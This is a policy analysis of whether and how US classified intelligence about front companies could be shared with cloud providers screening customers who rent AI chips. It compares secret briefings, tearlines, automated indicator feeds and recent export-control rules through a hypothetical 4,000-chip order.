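# Passing classified threat intelligence to cloud providers for customer screening

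## What cloud screening teams decide and what secret intelligence could add

Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the market when Allison and Triolo wrote *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024); the rest includes small companies that rent out little besides AI chips. Most AI developers rent because they can't afford their own data centers. When a provider accepts a customer, it may therefore be deciding who can use chips that the United States refuses to sell to some countries. The provider's screening team decides whether to accept, question, limit or refuse customers, using what customers tell them and what is in public records.

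Governments sometimes know more about a cloud customer than the provider does. An intelligence service may learn from an intercepted message or an informant that an ordinary-looking customer is a front company, which hides that the real buyer is a hostile state. Officials cannot simply tell the provider, because the information is secret. They could clear a few company employees to receive secrets and brief them, or pass on a warning that omits the source. They could also keep the list of names in government and match customers against it there, or not use the intelligence and rely mainly on what providers can see themselves. How much any of this would help depends on what a screening team can already work out alone.

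### Sign-up, expansion and use

Sign-up takes minutes for a small customer. In 2021, the Commerce Department asked what providers collect before they open an account. Companies answered that there was no uniform set of data, though they normally collected an email address and a payment method. Their answers appear in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Some customers rent from a reseller instead of dealing with the provider, and the reseller may keep no record of who they are.

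*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how customers order thousands of AI chips. Chips are scarce, so customers have to ask in advance. They want the chips in one tightly connected cluster, because training a model means moving a lot of data between them. An order of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer deals with a sales team. The provider may already look into the customer's background at this stage, if only to make sure that it gets paid. The request for more capacity is probably the best of the three moments for screening, because the customer expects questions and the provider has not yet handed anything over.

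Once the chips are running, the provider knows how many of each type a customer has used and for how long, because it bills by the chip-hour. It also knows how the chips are connected, because it wired them together. It generally does not see the customer's code or data. Contracts forbid it to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. It can be hard for the provider to tell even whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. From usage records, it might learn that a customer who promised a modest chatbot has kept a large cluster busy day and night for months, but it cannot learn who receives the finished model.

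Before deciding on a large order, a diligent team can collect the firm's registration papers, directors' names, bank details, and any ownership records that exist, and can search public lists. The most important here is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a license.

Screening against a list catches only the names on it, and BIS adds names to this one slowly and in bursts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 82 additions in March 2025, 61 more that autumn, and none in the first half of 2026. Subsidiaries are another gap. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but within two months it suspended the change until November 10, 2026, because of trade talks with China. Miller & Chevalier expected the rule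 to return on that date unless the talks led to another delay.

An alias is an even simpler way to get past a list. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS, that name was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and accepted combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. BIS charged that the company had "reason to know" because it was aware of circumstances that should have made it investigate further. A name check missed the listed military university, but Cadence's own lawyers eventually worked out the customer's identity from the available clues, without any secret intelligence.

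CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) repeats reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. If no one can publicly confirm where such a large buyer's chips went, a screening team with a few weeks and a folder of registration papers will not do better on a small buyer.

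### Three kinds of hostile customer

People who worry about hostile states using cloud services tend to have one of three types of customer in mind. The types differ enough that a measure aimed at one can miss the other two.

The first kind of problem customer rents chips to train a model, under one large contract that it keeps for months. Its account looks like any honest AI company's because it is doing the same work. No malicious software crosses the network, and no victim complains. The customer is a problem only because of who it is, so the only intelligence that helps is about its identity: who owns the firm, who pays it, and who will receive the model.

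A company that wants to copy an American model needs far fewer chips at the start. It opens cloud accounts, asks the model large numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. This practice, called distillation, was the subject of an advisory in September 2026. A screening rule that starts at thousands of chips would miss it. Distillation can be detected from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or near-identical streams of questions, and the company that serves the model is better placed to notice them than a provider that only rents out the machines. Intelligence can help by supplying technical details that link the accounts and by naming the laboratory that runs them.

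Hackers rent ordinary, often cheap servers to attack from. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who used American cloud services to steal trade secrets, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, then quickly moved to new servers. To catch such hackers, a provider wants specific technical traces, such as IP addresses, domains and software. Getting these quickly matters more than being certain who the hacker is, because a week later the hacker will have moved and the address may belong to an unrelated customer.

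American policy has grouped these customers together from the start. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for cloud customers. The order was about hacking and came just after the SolarWinds affair, in which operators linked to Russia broke into US government networks. Three years later, the department added the training of large AI models to the same draft. Allison and Triolo counted three problems that the rule was meant to solve: hacking from American servers, Chinese firms getting around chip controls, and a wider set of fears about advanced AI. The draft prescribed much the same checks for all three.

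### Why the intelligence is secret, and which kind is hardest to share

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm its disclosure would do to national security: damage for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret", and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". To see any of it, a person needs a security clearance, which is a finding by the government that it can trust that person with classified information up to a stated level. Reports based on especially sensitive intelligence collection are further restricted to people on a particular access list.

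To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. An official who wants to warn a cloud provider about a customer must therefore first have some reason to think that the provider is dealing with that customer. Often the government will know the name of the front company but not which providers it is approaching, while the provider knows only that the company has applied.

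The government is usually more concerned with protecting how it learned a fact than with protecting the fact itself. Intelligence officers use the term "sources and methods" for things like informants, tapped lines and broken codes. If officials in Washington read a military laboratory's mail and learn that a small trading firm buys for it, their access to the mail is much more sensitive than the fact about the firm. Anybody who learns that fact and wonders where it came from is closer to discovering the access.

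That danger is greater for some kinds of intelligence than for others. An indicator is a technical trace of hostile activity, such as an internet address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A provider can check its logs for an indicator automatically, and a match is meaningful even without an explanation. An indicator could usually have come from several sources. A victim's own security staff might have found the same address, so a hacker who sees it blocked learns little about who found it.

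Entity intelligence is the claim that a named person or company acts for a hostile state. The provider cannot test this claim against its logs, because a front company's logs look normal, so its staff must either take an official's word or find grounds of their own. The claim may also rest on something that only half a dozen people ever said or heard. If the provider acts on it, those people will have few possible explanations for how the provider found out.

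Unfortunately, screening customers who rent chips calls for this kind of intelligence, which is the hardest to pass on. Governments and companies can trade indicators in bulk to defend against hackers, but an indicator is close to useless against a front company that wants to train a model.

### Egan and Heim's proposal, and the rules as they stand

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a customer screening scheme for compute providers, modeled on the rules for banks. American banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Compute providers would do the same for the few customers who use enough computing power to build a frontier model. The threshold would be based on the total number of operations a customer's chips perform, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills.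 Egan and Heim suggested setting it initially at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. A customer's usage would trigger warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Under their list of checks, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and a tax number. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of every beneficial owner (anyone who holds at least a quarter of the firm or exercises substantial control over it). It would compare the answers with official registries, ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it, and then watch for use that does not match what the customer said.

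Under the scheme, government officials would set the threshold and revise it as training methods improve. They would also write the "high-risk" profiles that oblige a provider to file a report. The suggested warning signs include an appearance on a public list, directors with ties to a country of concern, internet addresses or heavy data traffic in such a country, and money of unclear origin. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to cut off a customer who broke its rules. Egan and Heim also asked for guidance on antitrust law so that rival providers could share information. Otherwise a customer might split one big job into small orders at several companies, much as bank customers learned to break up their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting line.

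Nothing on this list involves the government telling a provider what its intelligence agencies know about a particular customer. Almost all the information goes from the company to the government. Two footnotes mention intelligence work, one as a safeguard against dangers that fall below the threshold and the other as a way for officials to look for evasion, such as secret resale of computing power. The authors expected hostile buyers to keep disguising themselves, but thought the customers would be few enough for officials to investigate them and make spot checks. That might work, but a careful front company would have local directors, local internet addresses and a plausible investor. The scheme would record these details, and none of them would trigger the suggested warning signs.

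The United States has adopted only pieces of such a system. Under the 2021 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in January 2024 that providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly and ineffective. Comments closed that April, and the Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's tracker page, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, still lists it as "processing consultation", and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as not enacted. The reporting requirement also lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. A January 2026 chip export rule contains a narrow screening condition. To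 get a license to send chips of the Nvidia H200 class to China or Macau, an exporter must describe how the recipient will screen its remote users and list those with ties to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026). The newest measure goes furthest. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), but it sharply narrowed that position on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license when overseas data centers supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under US arms embargo. It also requires "robust due diligence" on who owns the customer.

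Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this last rule requires a license when whoever supplies or transfers the chips has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such a company above a set volume. A secret warning to a provider could therefore mean that a contract that was lawful without a license now needs one.

### An invented case: 4,000 chips

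In a hypothetical case, a firm asks to rent 4,000 AI chips from an American cloud provider for six months. The firm registered five months ago in a third country that is not under a US arms embargo, and it says it wants to train a language model for businesses in its region. Its papers are in order, its two directors are local citizens, and its deposit has arrived from a local bank. Neither the firm nor anyone connected with it appears on a public list.

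The order is large by any of the measures above. Suppose the chips are Nvidia H200s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40 percent of that in real use. Together they would perform 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the firm would set off the first warning after about ten weeks and reach Egan and Heim's starting threshold after about 145 days, shortly before the lease ends. The November 2026 rule measures capacity instead of accumulated use. Its threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, and this order is more than five times that size.

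Exceeding the threshold is not a concern if the customer is what it claims to be, and nothing in the provider's file suggests otherwise. A large order from a young company is a reason to ask more questions, but many AI companies fit that description.

Meanwhile, an American intelligence agency intercepts a message from a purchasing officer at a military laboratory in an embargoed country. The officer names the firm as the laboratory's buyer but doesn't mention which cloud provider it has approached. The agency classifies the report Top Secret because the laboratory's staff believe the channel is safe and perhaps only five of them have ever seen the firm's name.

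## Clearing company staff and briefing them in secret

The most direct way to use the intercepted message is to show it to someone who works for the cloud provider. The government would give an employee a security clearance, take her into a secure room and let her read the whole report.

### The case for showing her everything

Intelligence is sometimes wrong, and if an official says only that a customer works for a foreign military, the provider can't judge whether the claim is true. The full report shows the evidence for it. In the 4,000-chip case, the evidence is one message from a purchasing officer, who was in a position to know and was writing on a channel he trusted. The employee could see for herself that this is better evidence than gossip from a rival trading firm.

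She could also see the weak points. The officer probably wrote the firm's name in another language, perhaps in another alphabet, and small trading companies often have names that differ by a single word, so the firm in the message may not be the one that applied. Even if it is, it might buy microscopes for the laboratory and run an ordinary AI business on the side. Someone who has read the application would think to ask about this, but the analyst who wrote the report might not, because he has probably never seen how a company orders chips.

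The employee would add what the provider knows about the applicant. The provider has the applicant's phone numbers, bank details and login addresses, and its sales staff have talked to the applicant's engineers. If one of those engineers used to publish papers from the laboratory, that would almost confirm that the applicant is the front company. If the agency has the front company's registration number and it belongs to a different firm, the applicant is probably innocent.

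A provider that refuses an honest startup could ruin it, and the startup would never find out why. If the provider instead accepts a front company for a military laboratory, the laboratory gets a cluster it cannot legally buy. The harm from either mistake is a good reason to let someone outside the government question the intelligence, but that person might still be unable to act on the answers.

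Companies do get such briefings. The Information interviewed six people who had attended classified meetings at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Intel and other companies heard top-secret intelligence there about threats to their systems from Chinese, Russian and Iranian hackers. Officials and company staff both described how attackers had operated, so each side could question the other. But these companies came to protect their own networks, whereas a cloud provider that is told a customer is a front company helps enforce the government's chip controls and loses a large contract by doing so.

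### From sponsor to secure room

The American system for sharing classified information with companies grew out of defense contracting. A company that builds a radar needs to read the classified specification, so in 1993 President George H. W. Bush set up the National Industrial Security Program under Executive Order 12829. The detailed rules are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation. But a cloud provider with a suspicious customer has no classified contract to carry out.

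President Obama expanded private companies' access to classified information through three executive orders. Executive Order 13549, in 2010, set common rules for sharing classified information with state and local officials and private companies. It normally limits their clearances to the Secret level, with case-by-case exceptions. Executive Order 13636, in 2013, told officials to speed up clearances for employees of critical infrastructure companies. Executive Order 13691, in 2015, brought the Department of Homeland Security into the industrial program. Under a part of the manual reproduced in FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP*, the department can clear people at private companies and share classified information with them. It also does most of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do.

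The stated purpose of that last arrangement is to improve the sharing of cybersecurity information. This fits the hacker who rents a server to launch attacks much better than it fits the firm with 4,000 chips. Officials might be able to stretch the purpose to cover the firm, but only if they were willing to.

Whichever route they use, a government agency must first decide that the employee or company needs a clearance and sponsor them for it. Neither can apply on its own. Five agencies oversee companies in the industrial program: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, is not one of the five and would have to work through one of them.

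The employee then fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers, which can take months, and an agency decides whether to trust her. She normally has to be an American citizen, which excludes many people who work in cloud companies. Even after a favorable decision, the eCFR text requires her to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

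To keep classified material on its own premises, the company also needs a facility clearance. The government clears the company's most senior manager and its security officer, and checks whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. The company must disclose, for example, whether a foreign person holds 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, and whether it has foreign directors, large foreign debts or a heavy dependence on foreign revenue. A company with a foreign owner can still qualify if the owner agrees to limits on its control. These can go as far as a proxy agreement, under which American citizens approved by the government run the business and the owner gives up most of its control. A young company that raised money abroad to buy AI chips might decide that a few briefings don't justify such limits.

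The process is shorter if the employee only needs to listen. The manual leaves agencies free to give classified information to any individual they choose, outside the industrial program. An official can therefore brief an employee once in a government room, and she leaves with nothing on paper. The FBI did this in 2013, after hackers had repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. It gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances, some for just a day, and told them by secure video link in its field offices who was behind the attacks. This case is closer to customer screening than most, because the secret was an identity. But the banks already knew that they were under attack, and learning the attacker's name did not oblige them to turn away business.

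In the 4,000-chip case, the report is Top Secret and probably has its own access list, so even an employee with the right clearance would have to sign a further agreement before reading it. She could not bring her phone into the room where she reads it, and she would have to leave any notes there.

Being cleared to read a report doesn't give a company employee permission to use it. The agency that collected the intelligence can mark it "originator controlled", which means that nobody may pass it on without that agency's consent. Acting on a report can reveal as much as repeating it, and British officials have a separate term, "action-on", for permission to do something that might expose a source. The agency therefore has to agree both to the briefing and to the company's refusal of a customer. It will often prefer to wait, because it could lose the intercept if the company refuses the customer,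 while the benefit goes mostly to the Commerce Department's export controls.

### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

A US program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services has let companies act on classified intelligence without explaining themselves. The Department of Homeland Security ran it through what is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the trade publication HSToday, the program dates from 2013 and gave participating companies classified indicators that the government had vetted.

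According to a CISA fact sheet (2021), the agency gave secret indicators to accredited companies, which used them to protect their own customers. When an employee of a protected company clicked on a malicious link, one service checked the domain against the secret list and blocked the connection. Another service filtered email, and a third monitored records of network traffic and sent alerts. CISA did not monitor the customers' networks itself. Any organization based in the United States could sign up.

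CISA's *Detection and Prevention* points out that customers needed no secure rooms or cleared employees. A small business could therefore benefit from secret information without having access to it. This model is attractive for small cloud providers, because a cleared company could hold a secret list of front companies and check applicants on the providers' behalf.

The comparison fails once there is a match, because automation makes it easier to find the customer but not to explain the refusal. Blocking a domain name needs no explanation. A small provider that gets a match on an applicant, however, has to turn down a paying customer on the word of another company, which may be a competitor and has just seen the provider's list of prospects. The accredited company could say "no" on the government's behalf but could not give the provider a reason.

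The program also seems to have stayed small. In 2021, eight years after it began, only AT&T, Lumen and Viasat were offering the service. CISA now keeps its page for the program's privacy assessment, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, in an archive of material that may be out of date. The archive notice doesn't mention a closure, and it is unclear whether any company still sells the service.

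### Britain's Industry 100

A British scheme called Industry 100 brings company staff into government instead of sending intelligence out to companies. Since 2017, people from industry have worked part-time at the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, after security vetting. Their employers continue to pay them.

An employee seconded from a cloud provider could explain to analysts how customers order chips and which details a provider records. The analysts could then look for those details in their own reports. This would help with one of the problems in the 4,000-chip case, where the agency has a firm's name but doesn't know what else to look for. A secondment would also give both sides time to learn each other's work before anything urgent happens, which a one-day briefing cannot do.

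However, the secondee is there to help the centre. If she recognizes one of her employer's customers in a report, she can't tell the company's screening team when she is back at her desk the next day unless she has permission to use the information. An American employee who has flown in for a briefing needs the same permission. If the secondee got it more easily, every rival provider without a secondee would have reason to complain.

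### What changed in 2026

In section 4(c) of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, President Trump directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to set up partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, by October 3. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI technologies, including from distillation. They may include threat intelligence, joint security research, help with vetting personnel, and better protection for data centers.

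The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden's White House described that document as directing agencies to provide AI developers with timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. Trump's version requires partnerships but lists threat intelligence only as something they "may" include. This weakens the written duty to share, but it may matter little in practice, because an agency that didn't want to share a report under Biden's memorandum could usually decide that it wasn't timely.

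It is debatable whether section 4(c) covers customer screening. Its aim is to stop foreigners from stealing or copying American AI, and a front company that rents chips to train its own model does neither. But the memorandum's definition of the "AI technology stack" includes chips, data centers and cloud services, so officials could reasonably treat misuse of a cluster as a threat to American AI technology. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, and the Secretary of Commerce is not one of them, which suggests that the drafters did not have customer screening in mind. The help with vetting could mean clearing company staff to read secrets, or helping AI companies check that their own researchers are not spies.

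Section 3(b) of the memorandum could make access to intelligence depend on a company's standing with the administration. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year on certain grounds, including threat intelligence sharing. A provider in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore keep its briefings only under a temporary exception. If it lost its last classified contract, it could also lose the reason for its facility clearance.

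Some information sharing was already under way. Four AI companies, including Google, have agreements with the Pentagon for prototype AI systems, and The Intercept (2026) found that all four contain a clause on sharing information in both directions. Under its agreement, Google is to inform the department's strategy on advanced AI. On December 8, the NSA said that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It was responding to reports that it was holding back AI research on cryptography. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the NSA is considering whether to require government clearances for such research when it is sensitive. This would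 put more cleared people inside AI companies, but they would be cryptographers, not the staff who screen customers.

The same day, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving secret briefings to leading American AI companies. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as describing top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work, meant to help American companies keep their lead. The Russian state outlet RT (2026), summarizing the Post's story, said the CIA had set up an internal division for the briefings. The Post's sources named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as recipients, but the newspaper could not confirm which companies were taking part or how detailed the material was.

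These briefings show that the government is willing to share top-secret material with AI companies, but not that it does so for customer screening. Both accounts describe the subject as China's progress in AI, and neither mentions cloud customers. Google is the only one of the three largest cloud providers on the sources' list. If Amazon and Microsoft are not included, the briefings leave out much of the market where a front company would look for chips.

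### Secrets for commercial gain

The CIA briefings appear to break with a long-standing policy. The Hindustan Times' *CIA sharing top secret intelligence with US AI companies* (2026) notes that American spy agencies were not supposed to give companies foreign trade secrets for a competitive advantage. President Obama included a version of the rule in a 2014 directive on electronic surveillance, which let agencies collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security but not to help American businesses compete. President Biden repeated the restriction in a 2022 order.

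There were practical reasons for the rule against spying to benefit American companies. An agency with a valuable foreign design would have to decide which American company should get it. Other governments would treat every American company as a customer of the CIA. The United States had also spent years complaining that China hacked foreign companies to benefit its own, and that complaint depended on being able to say that Americans did not do the same. Someone who accepts these reasons may worry that secret briefings for cloud providers would break the rule a second time.

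The reply is that a customer's real identity is not a trade secret in the relevant sense. A provider that learns an applicant is a front for a military laboratory gets no new technology and loses a sale. The disclosure is meant to keep chips from a hostile military, a purpose the old policy always allowed. This seems right for the 4,000-chip case, because the intercepted message names a buyer and contains nothing about how the laboratory trains its models.

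Some reports will be harder to share, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models as well as renting out chips. Suppose that an intercept names the front company and describes the model that the laboratory wants to train, the method it has chosen and the number of chips it thinks it needs. An employee who reads all of it learns something that her company's own researchers would like to know. The agency could remove the technical details, but she needs some of them to judge whether the order matches the laboratory's plans. The commercial rule is therefore a reason to show her less, even though the best argument for these briefings is that she should see everything.

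A workable compromise would be to exclude people who build models from the briefings and to bar those who attend from working on models. Banks use similar barriers to separate staff who advise on a merger from staff who trade the shares. The barriers don't always hold, but they are better than relying on everyone to disregard what they read.

### Large providers and small ones

Secret briefings also favor large companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have sold the Pentagon cloud services for classified work under a joint contract since 2022, so they have cleared employees and secure rooms. A company with 40 employees and a warehouse of AI chips usually has neither. Large providers would get warnings that help them avoid dangerous customers and penalties, while small ones would have to rely on public records.

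Briefing only the largest providers is unfair, but the greater worry is that it could steer the worst customers toward the providers least able to recognize them. A front company turned down by one provider could take the same papers to a smaller one that had not been briefed.

Supporters can answer that a small provider doesn't need a secure room of its own. An agency could invite its chief executive to a government office for an afternoon, much as the FBI did with the bankers, and Homeland Security could handle the security work for companies that have no security officer. These answers are sensible for an American company that officials already know about, but less helpful for a reseller they don't know about or an overseas data center whose managers are not American citizens. The second gap is important because the November 2026 chip rule is about overseas data centers.

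### The 4,000-chip order in the briefing room

The agency must first decide whom to invite, but it doesn't know which provider has the application. It could read the front company's name to cleared staff from every large provider, but each additional listener increases the risk of a leak. Suppose it takes that risk and the right provider's head of security is in the room.

She may not recognize the name, because the sales team handles new orders. It would be unwise to search for it in the customer database back at her office. That database is on an ordinary company network, and uncleared colleagues could see in its logs what she searched for right after a secret briefing. It would be safer to bring a printed list of everyone who has recently asked for more than 1,000 chips to the briefing and check the name against it in the room. The list would be short, and in this case the firm is on it.

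She now wants the screening team to refuse a customer whose file is clean, but she can't tell them why. The manual defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so even a broad hint could count as disclosure. If she is senior enough, she could order the refusal without giving a reason. But the sales manager would ask why the company was giving up tens of millions of dollars, and the lawyers would want something in the file in case the customer sued. Her colleagues also know that she has a clearance, so they could infer much of the reason from her silence. A made-up reason would be worse, because the company might later have to defend it in court.

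Her best option at this point is to ask the team to look more closely at the company, without telling them about the briefing. The team could request the local investor's accounts, interview the firm's engineers and ask who will use the finished model. An order this large from a five-month-old company would justify these questions anyway, so she would not have to deceive anyone. The team might then find its own grounds for turning the company down. But a careful front company will have prepared for these questions, and if its answers are good, the team will recommend accepting it.

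The briefing may have put her employer at legal risk. Courts often treat a senior manager's knowledge as the company's, so if the chips are overseas and the laboratory ultimately owns the firm, what she learned could trigger the November rule's license requirement. She would then be forbidden to tell the people who would have to apply for the license. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise against attending any briefings, and section 4(c) covers only willing companies.

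Most of these problems come from clearing the wrong person. If the government also cleared the head of the screening team, a company lawyer and an executive with the power to turn down the contract, these three and the person already cleared could read the report, question the analyst and reach a decision together. The rest of the company would hear only that the executive had declined the order, which happens often enough for ordinary commercial reasons. This is achievable for a large American provider if the government clears the group in advance.

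The four employees would still need the agency's permission to refuse the customer, and the agency may decide that a sudden rejection would put the intercept at risk. They would then have to handle the application as if they had never read the report, even though they knew who the customer was.

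## Sharing warnings with the sources removed

At the end of the 4,000-chip case, four employees know who the customer is and can't tell their colleagues. An official could have avoided this by leaving out how the government identified the customer and sending the provider an unclassified warning that anyone at the company could read.

### A warning that everyone can read

The head of security could forward a warning with its sources removed to the screening team and to the sales manager who is about to lose a large contract, so they wouldn't have to guess why the company was turning the customer down. The company's lawyers could keep the warning in the customer's file and produce it if the customer sued. If the chips were overseas, the company could attach it to a license application.

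An unclassified warning can also go to the small providers and overseas data centers that secret briefings leave out. If one provider turned down a front company, staff at the next provider it tried would then have read the same warning.

Such warnings spread quickly. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies published one about Chinese companies copying American AI models. Within two days WaterISAC, the group that passes security information to American water utilities, had sent it to them in a notice, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), even though it considered the subject outside their usual concerns.

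A provider can also automate the check by loading a suspect firm's name and registration number into the software that already compares applicants with the Entity List. The software would check every new application within seconds, whereas the cleared employee with her printed list can check a few dozen customers at each briefing.

These advantages are considerable, but they depend on what is left in the warning after the agency has protected its source.

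### From a secret report to a tearline

Intelligence officers call the shareable part of a report a "tearline". On a paper report, the sensitive details went above a line and a safer version went below it, so that a reader could tear off the bottom and pass it on. Intelligence Community Directive 209, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2012, requires a tearline to convey the substance of a report without identifying its sources and methods. Agencies are supposed to write it for the broadest possible readership. A tearline can still be classified; for example, a Top Secret report might have a Secret tearline.

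The agency that collected the intelligence controls what goes below the line. Its analyst may write a tearline along with the report, or the Commerce Department may ask for one later. A reviewer then considers what a hostile reader could work out from each detail. The tearline must leave out the informant's name, the intercepted channel, and exact quotations, because the person who wrote the words would recognize them. A precise date may be changed to "recently", since the date would narrow down which conversation the agency overheard. If the report also draws on another agency's material, that agency must agree to the tearline too.

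The reviewer may also remove the best evidence that the warning is true. The phrase "a source with direct access" would reassure a provider, but it would alert the laboratory to a leak. Tearlines therefore tend to be vague about how the government knows something, which makes it hard for readers to judge how sure the government is.

Since 2013, Executive Order 13636, which also sped up clearances, has directed officials to write unclassified warnings for companies. It calls for reports on cyber threats that identify a specific target, and for quick delivery to that target. Unlike a bank that hackers plan to attack, a cloud provider about to make a profitable sale is not a target in the ordinary sense.

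Sharing of an unclassified warning can still be restricted. Security staff use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far a recipient may pass something on. TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. TLP:AMBER allows them to tell colleagues and clients who need to know, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as all cloud providers, and anyone may publish a TLP:CLEAR document. The labels have no legal force of their own, so an employee who leaks a TLP:RED email mainly risks being excluded from future warnings, rather than the prison sentence that leaking a classified report could bring.

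### The intercept at three levels

Suppose that the agency agrees to consider a tearline for the intercepted message. The full report contains the purchasing officer's name, the date, the channel, his words and the name of the firm, here called Firm X. A Secret version might read:

> A military laboratory in Country A buys equipment through Firm X, a company registered in Country B. The information is reliable.

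A reader of this version can't check the translation of the firm's name, see whether the officer was writing about chips, or tell whether "reliable" refers to one message or ten. But removing the sources may let the agency drop the special access list. Company employees can normally get Secret clearances, though most of the screening team still can't read the warning.

An unclassified version marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT might read:

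> Firm X, registered in Country B, may be acquiring computing power for a military end user. Providers should review any dealings with it.

Now the whole team can read the warning, but they don't know which country or laboratory to ask about. If one of Firm X's engineers used to publish papers from the laboratory, nobody on the team would have a reason to notice. The warning's "may be" could mean anything from a rumor to near certainty. Still, the team has Firm X's name, which is enough to put the order on hold.

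The agency will probably refuse to release this version, because the name is the most sensitive thing in it. Perhaps five people at the laboratory have seen the name, and an email to 50 providers would reveal it to hundreds.

A public version, marked TLP:CLEAR, would leave the name out:

> Military organizations in embargoed countries use newly registered companies in third countries to rent AI chips. Providers should take extra care with young companies that place large orders.

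The agency could release a warning about large orders from young companies without much worry, but anyone could have written it without an intercept. Suppose a provider gets 200 large orders a year, 40 of them fit the description, and one of the 40 comes from a front company. To be sure of checking that one, the screening team would have to investigate 39 honest companies as well. The team should already have been asking young companies about large orders. Front companies can also read public warnings, and the next one might buy an older firm and rent through it.

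Analysts can sometimes get around this by finding the same fact elsewhere. Once they know that Firm X buys for the laboratory, they can look for traces of the connection in company registries, customs records and academic papers. If they find any, they can base the warning on public material and leave out the intercept. A similar practice by police in criminal cases is controversial because it can hide from defendants how an investigation began. A customer that loses a contract has less at stake, though it too would never learn what prompted the inquiry. The method works only if the front company was careless somewhere, and Firm X's file suggests it was not.

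### Channels for defending networks

After approving a warning, an agency needs a way to send it to providers. The United States has several channels for this, but officials designed them mainly to stop hackers and fix software.

The fastest way to share these warnings is Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA runs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. A government server then sends it indicators in real time, without anyone having to read them. Most of these indicators come from government agencies. Some come from classified collection, but the indicators themselves are unclassified. The program therefore already does for internet addresses roughly what a tearline does for a report.

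The program defines an indicator as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or already over. Firm X's name suggests none of these. The data format could carry a company's name, but the feed goes to equipment that protects the network and has no access to sales applications. A provider could fairly easily connect the feed to its sign-up software. Deciding what the software should do about a match would be harder, because the provider can't use the feed to ask for more information.

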